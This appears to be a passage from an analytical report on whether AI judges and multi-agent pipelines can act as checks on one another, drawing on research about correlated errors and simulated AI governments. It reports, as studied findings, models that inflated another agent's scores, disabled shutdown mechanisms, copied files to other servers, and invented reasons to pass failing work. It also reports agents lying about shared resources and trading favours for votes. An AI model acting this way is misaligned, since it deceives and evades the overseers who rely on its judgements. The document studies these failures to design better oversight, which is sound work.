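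Goujon makes it harder to loosen a rule than to tighten one. Raising a limit or allowing a new kind of action requires two signatures in advance, one from the person who sets the system's goals and one from the person who audits its rules. Either person can tighten a rule alone, with immediate effect. At the purchasing company, both people would have had to approve the higher limit and the supplier's exemption, and either could later have reversed them. Goujon's list of loosening changes does not include redirecting the monitor's reports, which did at least as much harm.

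Suppose, for illustration, that each of two signers wrongly approves 10% of the requests they should refuse. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 1% of those requests. Without an expiry rule, undeserved powers would still accumulate, but ten times more slowly than with one signer. If both signers defer to the same finance director, the second signature may add almost nothing. Goujon concedes that the model has no strong technical defence against an insider who signs a harmful rule, because the checkpoint cannot distinguish it from a legitimate one.

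Keeping the signers independent also costs money. In Goujon's central estimate for a company with 500 software components, the equivalent of two full-time employees fills all five human roles, but their pay still makes up 60% of the system's running costs. A company trying to save money would probably start there. If both signers came to depend on the same manager, their signatures would look just as valid.

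## Experiments on whether an AI judge is independent of what it judges

Having a second AI approve the first one's work helps only if the second catches mistakes that the first misses. Two AI models usually make some of the same mistakes, and several experiments have tried to measure how many.

### The arithmetic of false agreement

Suppose a planner considers a stream of requests for wider powers, all of which it ought to drop, and submits the ones it thinks are sound to a judge. Let *p*₁ be the share that the planner wrongly thinks are sound, and *p*₂ the share that the judge would wrongly approve if it saw them all. Their *error correlation*, *ρ*, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make them together. The share of requests that gets past both is:

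False agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from the models erring on the same cases. If each model errs 10% of the time, the square root is 0.09, so false agreement is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Error correlation | Bad requests that both models accept | Undeserved powers after 1,000 bad requests, if grants are permanent |
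|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.36, the planner submits 100 out of 1,000 bad requests, and the judge approves 42 of those. A company that had tested the judge on a random sample of bad requests would have measured a 10% error rate and expected it to approve only ten.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

In a November 2026 experiment, reported in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana had 15 models from five families assess the same true and false claims. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and inspect them, so the researchers could use *probes*, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the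 same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families.

Mixing families therefore made the models' mistakes less correlated, but it barely changed how many false claims both missed. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The makeup of the sample partly explains this result. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When the researchers left them out, mixing families reduced false agreement by about one percentage point with one probe and not at all with the other. The main reason is that the correlation term in the formula made up only about half of false agreement, so a modest fall in correlation has little effect on the total.

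A judge's accuracy often matters more than its independence. In the example of two models that each err 10% of the time with a correlation of 0.36, replacing the judge with one that errs 5% of the time would cut false agreement from 4.2% to 2.9%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 alone would cut it only to 3.3%. A judge from another family that erred 15% of the time would be no improvement, since false agreement would be 4.3% even with the correlation at 0.26.

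Individual pairs in the experiment ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a company would learn much more from testing the two models it plans to use, on its own kind of work, than from checking that different developers made them.

These figures may be optimistic for an ordinary pipeline. Most companies read a model's written answers, which had a higher rate of false agreement (13.3%) than probes (9.1%) when Gorbett and colleagues compared the two at equal acceptance rates. The models also assessed fixed claims, and the researchers think errors may correlate more when models assess each other's work.

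Measuring false agreement normally requires an answer key, which a company rarely has. The researchers partly got around this by asking both models about a claim and its opposite in separate questions, for example whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, and no one needs an answer key to know it. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written answers were false, and this check could prove that at least 2–11% were. The purchasing company could ask its planner and judge whether fewer than twelve pumps are in stock, and separately whether twelve or more are. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

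### Better models share more of their mistakes

This problem may not fade as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers tempt almost everyone. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Progress therefore lowers the error rates in the formula but may raise the correlation, so false agreement may fall more slowly than a company would expect from the models' accuracy.

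Kim and colleagues also used a leading model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The leading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It is still sensible to choose a judge that is a stronger model than the planner, but the judge will overrate the planner's work where they share mistakes.

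Shared mistakes on easy questions are more worrying than shared mistakes on very hard ones, because most models fail on very hard questions and two that fail there together may have little else in common. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, compared 18 models on questions about biology and psychology, then had three models judge answers about law and business. Ordinary error correlation in biology and psychology barely predicted which models' answers a judge would approve too readily in law and business (a rank correlation of 0.06). A measure that gave more weight to failing together on easy questions predicted it moderately well (0.51). A company that measures error correlation on a general benchmark may therefore learn little about how its judge will treat purchase orders.

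The same researchers tried to use this measure to improve a panel of three judges, and here too almost all of the benefit came from accuracy. A simple majority vote was right 84.7% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges raised this to 88.1%, and also penalising shared failures raised it to 88.2%.

### Nine judges that count as two

If one judge shares too many mistakes with the planner, a company might add more judges and let them vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

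The average error correlation between two judges was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of unrelated votes that would carry the same information:

Effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For this panel, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, or about 2.2 independent votes. The total would be nine if the judges' errors were unrelated and one if they always erred together. At this correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

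The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more often than the best single judge (71.8%). Kohli estimates that a majority of nine judges with the same individual error rates but unrelated mistakes would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Nine unanimous approvals in a log are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear.

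Choosing judges from different developers did not make their errors independent. A smaller panel with the best model from each of the seven developers had only 1.9 effective votes. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two models came from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, raising the average correlation to 0.456.

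Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.7 effective votes. Kohli also estimates that groups of ten human annotators would have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours the humans because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of them chose, so a majority of them could never be wrong.

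A panel can still be useful when its number of effective votes is low. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), a team at Amazon had seven models, each with three different prompts, judge whether product descriptions supported a given detail, such as a laptop stand being silver. The 21 model-prompt combinations had an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 votes, almost the same as Kohli's panel. Yet no single combination beat the majority vote. Three models from different developers scored 91.8%, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

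The scoring favored the majority somewhat, because the team accepted 89% of its labels without human review on the grounds that the majority agreed with them. An expert then checked 400 of those labels and overturned only 12, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole result. None of the 12 were among the 100 labels in that sample on which all 21 versions had agreed. Whether a description mentions a silver finish is a clearer question than whether one sentence implies another. The same amount of overlap can therefore be harmless in one task and serious in another, and a judge of requests for wider permissions will often face the less clear kind of question.

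### A second reviewer for code and documents

In all of these experiments, models classify short claims or answers. Reviewing a piece of work is closer to what a judge does in a pipeline, and a different model seems to help more with that task. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, used 30 pieces of work written by Claude Opus 4.6: ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude then planted five errors in each piece, or 150 in all. Three outside models and Claude reviewed the work under ten sets of conditions, in 900 sessions.

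In the main comparison, Claude reviewed each piece it had written, using a fresh session without the original conversation, and found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%).

The false-agreement formula applies here too. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%, so if their misses were independent, 35.9% of the errors would have escaped both. In fact 43.3% did, which implies an error correlation of about 0.31. The second reviewer's mistakes were far from independent of the first's, but adding it was still useful because a single reviewer missed so many errors.

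It is unclear whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different or because it was better. Song compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 29 pieces where every session had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference too small to rule out chance. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work, which suggests that being different is not enough.

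The size of the gain is also uncertain. Each kind of review ran three times, and the headline figures come from the most favourable combinations. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% of the errors and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0–42.7%. The ranges do not overlap, so the mixed pairs seem to have an advantage, but it could easily be smaller than 14 points. Song scored the reviews with software that matched their wording against a Korean-language list of errors. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, so the software may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

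The best reviewer depended on the kind of work. Claude's fresh reviews scored highest on code when the scoring penalized false alarms, but every outside model did better than Claude on the tutorials. A company could therefore assign each kind of request to the reviewer that does best on it, instead of looking for one judge that is independent in general.

### A judge that sees the problem and approves anyway

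A judge can also approve a request that it recognises as bad. Levinson and Pildes argue that legislators often overlook abuses by a president of their own party, which is a similar failure. This partiality needs different remedies from a shared mistake. Better information would help a judge that misses a forged invoice, but not one that spots the forgery and approves the invoice anyway.

A company could test whether a judge is partial or has missed the problem with a request by showing it the request twice. One version would include the planner's name, the judge's history of working with the planner and the consequences of a refusal, and the other would leave these out. A judge that refuses only the stripped version is partial, while one that approves both has probably missed the problem. Partiality could not have affected the experiment in which Kim and colleagues used one model's answers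 as the answer key, because that model never graded anyone's work directly.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, which researchers from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks for partiality more directly. In its scenarios, a model works for a fictional company and has to evaluate another AI agent. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a later replication, describes the judging tasks in detail. In one, the judge scores 20 of the other agent's outputs, which the researchers chose because they ought to fail. The company will retire the agent if its score falls below a threshold. In another, the judge grades a year of financial results. They show steady losses and deserve a C under the company's guidelines, and a C means that the company shuts the other agent down.

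The judge learns about its past cooperation with the other agent from a company file, from its instructions or from a memory summary, which gives the relationship a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Nobody tells the judge to protect the other agent, but all eight models in the study sometimes did, and more often when the two had worked together well. Some inflated the agent's scores, and others disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the agent's files to another server.

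The models' written reasoning suggests that this was deliberate rather than a shared mistake. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons for marking wrong answers as right, and reasoned that this would lift the other agent above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown, and argued that the other agent deserved an appeal.

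The most striking rates are for actions other than judging. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted agent in 99.7% of trials, but this was sabotage that required access a well-designed pipeline would not give its judge. The researchers adjust the rate for inflated scores against a baseline, so it is not simply how often a failing agent passed.

Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that the models in the experiment may have recognised a simulation and responded to how the researchers had set it up. Peter Wallich, a researcher at the Constellation Institute, thought the study made the models seem too human when they were "just doing weird things". Yujin Potter, one of the study's researchers, replied that the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and makes no claim about motive. The outcome matters more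 to someone who relies on the judge, though knowing the motive would help predict when the behaviour will happen again.

Prompt wording is another possible explanation. Kahn describes Google DeepMind research in which models almost stopped trying to avoid their own shutdown once the prompts no longer stressed the goal's importance. The lead researcher on the peer-preservation study said its prompts never included such language.

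The replication tested five of the eight models, with 50 trials for each combination of model, task and relationship. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within ten percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

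The replication's most useful addition was to replace the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, there was no significant difference in how much they protected the human and the AI. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore a poor explanation for this behavior. The models may be reluctant to seriously harm anyone they have worked with, which would be a problem in an auditor even though it would be good in many other settings.

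*From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) proposes hiding from supervising agents which model produced the work they assess, which could reduce favouritism towards a particular model. But if judges protect human colleagues just as much, hiding the model's name will probably not be enough, and the operator should also hide the trust history and the consequences of a low score. The purchasing company's judge is not under pressure to protect the planner, because rejecting an order does not shut the planner down. It might be if the company began to retire planners whose orders were rejected too often and told the judge.

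Outside a test like this one, shared judgement and partiality can look identical. For instance, when simulated groups of agents built on the same model keep their leader, we cannot tell from the vote alone whether the agents think the leader is doing well or are reluctant to remove it.

### A judge facing many small steps

In all of these experiments, researchers score the judge on separate decisions. A participant that gathers power gradually makes a series of requests, each for slightly more than the judge last approved.

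Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner wants to raise its approval limit from $5,000 to more than $50,000. The judge refuses 99% of requests to do this in one step, so it looks strict. Twenty-five increases of 10% would also take the limit past $50,000, and the judge refuses each of these only 5% of the time. If its refusals are unrelated to one another and a single refusal ends the attempt, all 25 increases go through 28% of the time. If it always gives the same answer to similar requests, they all go through 95% of the time. If the planner can ask again after a refusal, unrelated refusals only slow it down, from 25 requests to about 26 on average.

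A real judge would probably fall between these cases, since the models in Jing's tests often changed their answer to the same case. Its standards might also shift over time. Claude Code's automatic reviewer sometimes allowed an action because the user had approved something similar before. A judge's own earlier approvals could have the same effect, making the twentieth increase look safe because it approved the first nineteen.

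Two studies from 2026 come closer to this situation, though neither gives an AI judge a series of increasingly large requests. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earliest and latest tenths of reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Averaged per reviewer, the approval rate rose less, from 30.5% to 36.6%, so much of the overall increase seems to come from differences in who was reviewing. The code may also have improved, so the study compared how 108 reviewers treated code from different agents, on the reasoning that better code from one agent should change approvals only for that agent. However, the reviewers judged separate pieces of work, and approving one did not make the next request larger.

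In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems step by step to trace errors through each run. The original error typically entered about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or tool flagged some problem in 31% of runs, but the response did not remove the error in any of them.

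In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two observations in its record showed what had gone wrong.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures do not show how often agents catch an early error in time. The errors were also mistakes about the task, not requests for more authority. But the results suggest that a judge may fail late in a series even when it has all the evidence it needs. Wang and colleagues conclude that independent judges who read the evidence the agents left unused could have caught many of these errors.

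An experiment on small steps could compare several ways of putting the same change to a judge.

| What the judge receives | What its answers would reveal |
|---|---|
| One request for the whole change | Whether it objects to the final result at all |
| A series of small requests, each showing only the current and proposed limits | Whether small steps get past it |
| The same series, with a record of its own earlier approvals | Whether precedent makes it more lenient |
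| The same series, with the original limit always visible | Whether a fixed starting point makes it more careful |
| A series of justified increases | Whether it refuses everything that looks like a series |

The main result would be how high the limit had risen when the judge first refused. Researchers could then add a second judge, from the same model family or a different one, and see whether it refused earlier. Error correlations measured on separate claims would not be enough to predict this, because two models that disagree about an isolated request might both approve the twentieth step if they see the same nineteen earlier approvals.

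## Simulated governments and firms run by AI agents

Besides a judge facing a series of requests, an institution has elections, rival offices and penalties, any of which might stop a participant that the judge lets through. In 2026 several researchers built small simulated institutions in which language models hold office, vote and punish one another.

### A manager nobody voted out

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play their Hierarchical Game. In each of 20 rounds, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a shared fund, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and splits equally. If all five contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. An agent that keeps its 20 while the others contribute everything ends with 45.6, so each has a reason to contribute less.

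One agent is the manager, and only it sees how much each agent contributed. Each round it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and up to 10 on rewards. Each token spent on punishment takes three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gives the target three, so spending five tokens to punish an agent more than cancels what that agent gained by holding back. Every five rounds the group holds an election. The manager defends its record, the candidates make speeches and send private offers to voters, and whoever gets the most votes becomes manager.

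When all five agents ran on the same model, the manager won all 27 elections. Groups that mixed models replaced the manager in 4 of 48 elections, or 8.3%. Random voting among five candidates would have replaced the manager about 80% of the time, so incumbents had an advantage.

Part of that advantage came from the voting rule, because the challengers split the votes that did not go to the manager. For example, a manager with two of five votes, including its own, beats three challengers who each vote for themselves, even though a majority wanted someone else. A runoff between the top two candidates would show how many of these managers had majority support.

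Seyedin and colleagues suggest that groups may need a mix of models to replace their leaders at all, but the sample is too small to establish this. Same-model groups reportedly held 27 elections without replacing a manager. If they replaced managers at the same rate as mixed groups, that would still happen about 10% of the time. The count of 27 is also hard to reconcile with the design, because six models playing five games each, with at least three elections per game, should have produced at least 90.

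### Was anyone better on offer?

Voters may keep a manager because it is competent, which is not entrenchment. When all the agents run on the same model, every challenger is a copy of the manager and probably shares most of its errors, so voters have little reason to expect a challenger to do better.

The study helps test this because some groups had a permanent manager and others passed the job to a different agent every round. Averaged over the six models, agents gained 302 tokens each under a permanent manager, 295 under an elected one and 299 under a rotating one, so forced turnover made almost no difference. GPT-4o was an exception. Its groups gained 305 tokens with rotation and only 270 with elections, but the study doesn't report how much results varied between games.

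Managers may not have mattered much in these groups. The share of rounds in which Grok 3 agents contributed anything rose from 16% to 100% with a manager, and Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager for the increase. But the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and in a separate experiment, messages without a manager raised the share to 95%.

In mixed groups, voters had more to gain from choosing well. When the researchers put one model in permanent charge of four workers from another, Claude workers contributed 10 tokens a round under a Qwen manager and almost 20 under a Grok manager. Keeping a Qwen manager when Grok was a candidate would therefore probably have been a mistake for a mixed group. But the study does not report who held office in the 44 mixed elections that changed nothing. In the four that changed the manager, the job passed between Claude and Grok, which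 Seyedin and colleagues rank as the two best managers. Participation in the mixed groups was also 99–100%, so voters had little reason to be dissatisfied.

The elections therefore show that incumbents were hard to remove, but not that groups kept a bad manager when a better one was available. Researchers could test whether groups do so by changing the manager's instructions halfway through the game so that it starts to serve itself at the group's expense.

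*LLM Economist* (2025) provides a clearer case of voters losing out, in a simulation where agents elect a planner who sets taxes. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25% worse off. In a run with 100 agents, leadership changed almost every tax year, so language models don't produce entrenchment in every setting.

### Paying the manager

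In one version of the Hierarchical Game, the manager also received a salary of five tokens a round. Private offers of favours for votes were more common in this version for five of the six models. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made none without the salary and between 1.4 and 7.2 per 100 agent-rounds with it (an agent-round is one agent playing one round). Qwen's rate rose from 12 to 26, and Claude's from 20 to about 24. GPT-4o made none either way.

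Seyedin and colleagues compare this with corruption, but some of the offers look more like ordinary campaigning. In one of their examples, Claude promises to reward agents who cooperate and asks for a vote. Nobody checked the software's classification of these messages against human judgement. Both sides kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. The result does support the narrower point that a model's behaviour without an incentive is a poor guide to its behaviour with one, since three models began making deals only once the office carried a reward.

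### Three charters for a government

S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated whole governments in which each agent played an institution, such as the treasury, the central bank or parliament, under one of three charters. The "communist" charter concentrates power in a central executive and planning authority. The "socialist" charter has an elected parliament, a constitutional court, an electoral commission and a labour council that takes part in policy. The "federal" charter separates the branches as in the United States, with two houses of Congress, courts, independent agencies and an audit office. All three are stylised, and the researchers warn against reading them as verdicts on real countries.

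Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged 28,112 transcript segments for abuse of office for private benefit. A run counted as a governance failure if the judge confidently flagged at least one segment as reasonably serious abuse.

| Model | Runs that failed, centralised charter | Runs that failed, collective oversight | Runs that failed, federal charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
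| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The safest reading of these results is that formally separating the branches gave no visible protection compared with centralisation. Claude failed twice as often under the federal charter as under the most centralised one, and committed severe corruption more often (40% of runs against 10%). But each figure comes from only ten runs, and if the two charters were equally prone to failure, a gap in failure rates at least this large would still appear about 17% of the time. GPT-5 mini did slightly better under the federal charter than under the centralised one. The difference between Claude's failure rates under the federal charter and under collective oversight, 80% against 10%, is too large to attribute to chance.

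### Does structure matter more than the model?

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that governance structure drives corruption more than the choice of model does, as long as the model doesn't fail everywhere. This holds for GPT-5 mini and Claude, whose failure rates change by 58 and 70 percentage points when the charter changes. Switching between the two models under the same charter changes the rate by at most 48 points.

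The result depends heavily on this exclusion, however. With all six models included, changing the model makes the largest difference. Under collective oversight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 10% of runs and three of the Qwen models failed in 100%. The small Qwen models may simply be bad at following the rules of their roles. The researchers instead suggest that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any structure, but that seems an unlikely explanation for a Qwen model with four billion parameters, which is far less capable than Claude.

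The charters also differ in their number of agents, institutions and economies, as well as in how they divide power. The federal government has 28 agents, the collective one 23 and the centralised one 21. Because one flagged segment is enough to fail a run, a government that produces more text has more chances to fail. The average run had about 156 segments. If each segment had a 0.5% chance of being flagged, 54% of runs of that length would fail, compared with 79% of runs twice as long. S P and Kumaraguru acknowledge that run length affects their measure.

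The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. The researchers had at least three people read each of 200 random segments. When the judge reported corruption, a majority of readers agreed 82% of the time, and the judge caught 74% of the segments that a majority considered corrupt. S P and Kumaraguru infer that their corruption rates are slightly too low. That may be true of segments, but one false alarm can fail an entire run, so the rates in the table could be too high.

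Other simulations suggest that both the rules and the model matter. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) tested different written rules on groups of six agents that gathered resources together, all running on the same model. On a scale that combines productivity, survival and lack of conflict, the groups scored 0 when told to sabotage their rivals, 0.25 when asked to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 0.56 when given specific instructions found by automated search.

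*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes Emergence World, a simulated town whose creators kept the starting conditions the same and changed only the model. One version developed a stable government, while in another, which ran on Grok, all ten agents died within four days. The creators ran each version only once, so chance could explain some of the difference.

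### One agent with more power than the rest

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) isolates the effect of unequal power. Four agents draw money from a shared pool of $120. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if they leave less than $12. In the equal version, each agent can take up to $30. In a second version, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" also chooses last and can take everything that remains.

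Across eleven models, the share of games in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was on average 35% lower with a boss than among equals, and 73% lower with a king. It was 87% lower when the king could also announce the size of the pool, which the others could not see. In the six models Borah examined most closely, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of these figures were too low, which would lead the others to take less and leave more for the king. In the purchasing company, the planner had a similar opportunity to mislead because it supplied the judge's facts.

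The word "king" might have prompted the models to act like tyrants in stories, so Borah reran the game on two models using neutral names. The results barely changed. The behaviour is not unique to AI. In the human experiment that inspired the game, which had only one round, kings took an average of $18.16. GPT-4o took $17.40 in its first round, and GPT-4o mini took $72.60.

### Agents that write their own laws

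In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents share a fishery and write its laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal, the agents vote on it, and laws that win a majority stay in force. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the share of runs in which the community survived without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%, though the evidence is weaker after correction for multiple comparisons. When the fishery could not feed all five, lawmaking barely helped, raising the success rate from zero to 2.5%. Letting one agent pass laws alone raised it to 15%, but that increase could also be due to chance.

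The agents often proposed laws to expel members and almost always voted them down. Rehm took one such law and varied only the timing of the expulsion. Agents voted for it 8% of the time when the ballot named someone who would have to leave at once, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would follow only in a later crisis. Most of them understood the delayed version, since two-thirds of their written reasons mentioned the expulsion. Showing them the full program lowered support for both versions, but the delayed one remained much more popular. Telling them who would eventually have to leave reduced its support to 33%.

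Of these simulations, the fishery one comes closest to the problem of power being consolidated in small steps. Voters approve a power that will harm somebody later, under conditions that have not arisen yet, much more readily than one that would do the same harm today. Turkish voters faced something similar in 2010, when they approved changes to the judicial council whose consequences took years to appear. The fishery result also suggests that showing voters the most harmful thing a proposal would allow, and whom it could affect, would be an easy safeguard.

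### Enforcement when the enforcer cheats

Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the simulated town with ten Grok agents to compare ways of enforcing rules. Software that refused harmful actions before they took effect prevented every crime. Punishing agents afterwards worked much worse. One agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 penalties in one study. The median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour.

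Their last study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which ran the town's enforcement. While that organisation was honest, nobody committed a crime. When the researchers made it cheat, its own agents committed 71 crimes. It upheld none of the 42 complaints against them and all 55 of its own false accusations against others. In another version, an action needed approval from every organisation except the one responsible for it. The same attempts to cheat produced no crimes or false convictions.

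These results follow almost directly from the design, because the second system never lets an organisation approve its own agents' actions. All three researchers helped create the technology behind that system, although they registered their predictions in advance and published every run. The agents' response was less predictable. The researchers expected the victims to stop complaining or strike back, but complaints from the two honest organisations rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, though none had succeeded. The rules allowed agents to propose expelling the cheating organisation's agents, but none did. Two simulated days may have been too short for them to organise, but a company should not assume that its agents will notice a captured judge and work around it.

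### What role-play can show

These experiments give good evidence that rules change how groups of agents behave. Borah's is especially convincing because it changes one agent's powers while keeping the model and the pool the same, and because neutral names made little difference when Borah tried them in the king version. A company could use this kind of experiment to compare two pipeline designs before giving either one real money.

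It is harder to say how often the same failures would occur in a real company, because losing tokens or leaving an imaginary fishery has no consequences outside the game, and the prompts largely determine which goals the agents pursue. In the Hierarchical Game, every agent was prompted to maximise its own earnings. Rehm found that under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time after reading one sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after reading one about self-interest. A small difference in wording can therefore affect agents' behaviour more than most of the institutional differences in these studies.

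The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o, used in both the Hierarchical Game and Borah's study, dates from 2024. Newer models might abuse power less or conceal the abuse better, and the results do not indicate which is more likely.

### Power that never grows

None of these simulations tests whether agents can resist gradual capture. The manager in the Hierarchical Game keeps the same budgets throughout, and the king has its full powers from the first round. S P and Kumaraguru's charters do not change during a run, and the cheating organisation controls enforcement from the start. *AgentCity* would not test this either, because its agents cannot amend the procedural rules.

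Two designs have some of the necessary parts. Rehm's laws accumulate, so one law can prepare the ground for another, but the agents cannot change how they vote on laws, and Rehm lists constitutional amendment as untested. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), simulated farms revise their own written constitutions after every round. Each farm's constitution is its only lasting memory, so new notes about which seeds grow well can crowd out or weaken its commitments to humans. This resembles erosion by convenience, but each farm edits its own rules rather than removing a check that someone else relies on.

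A direct test could start with a manager whose only power is to punish. Every five rounds, the manager would ask for one more power, such as a larger budget, a longer term or control over what the other agents see, and the group would vote on it. A second set of groups would vote on all the powers at once, and in a third set, each power would lapse after five rounds unless the group renewed it. The researchers would then secretly instruct each manager to enrich itself and see which groups could still vote it out.

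## Which political safeguards carry over to agent pipelines

Until someone runs an experiment like that, a company building a pipeline has to judge each political safeguard on indirect evidence from how it worked in governments and how agents have behaved in tests and in use. A few safeguards look stronger in a pipeline than in a state because software can enforce them, but those that relied on people wanting to keep their posts and powers look weaker.

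### How an agent differs from an official

Officials often defend the powers of their offices. Models have sometimes resisted shutdown in tests, but nobody has shown that a model acting as a judge would defend its powers against the company that writes its instructions. The company could instruct the model to guard those powers, but it could also delete that instruction later.

Changing an agent is also much faster than changing a court. According to Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), Viktor Orbán's government needed three years to capture Hungary's Constitutional Court, even with a majority large enough to amend the constitution. The finance department could replace the purchasing pipeline's judge agent in minutes with one that behaves identically except towards a single supplier. The new judge would have no memory of the old one and no fellow judges to inform it of the change.

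The ability to copy models removes another obstacle to consolidating power. A government that wants loyal judges has to find many loyal people, some of whom may change their minds, while a company needs only one compliant model because it can run as many copies as it likes.

But these same properties help anyone trying to protect a check. An auditor can put a thousand trial cases to a model before it starts work and again after every update, which nobody can do with a prospective constitutional judge. The auditor can also replay a decision with one detail changed, such as the supplier's name, to see whether the verdict changes. Each case needs several runs, because the models in Jing's tests often contradicted themselves. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than at work.

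The tests should also include actions that ought to succeed. One defect Jing found made part of the prototype refuse every request of a certain kind, which anyone counting refusals would have mistaken for increased strictness.

Software can also enforce duties that officials can ignore. Poland's president declined to swear in judges, and nobody could make him. A payment system that requires the judge's approval will reject an unapproved payment whatever the finance director wants, at least until someone changes the system. An agent judge is unlikely to defend its own independence, but people can protect that independence more thoroughly than they could protect a human judge's.

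### Nine safeguards and their counterparts

| Political safeguard | Counterpart in a pipeline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate appointment | Someone outside the planner's department picks the judge's model and instructions | Carries over with changes |
| Security of tenure | That department cannot replace, retrain or reinstruct the judge alone | Carries over with changes |
| Fixed jurisdiction | Software sends the judge every order of a given kind | Carries over |
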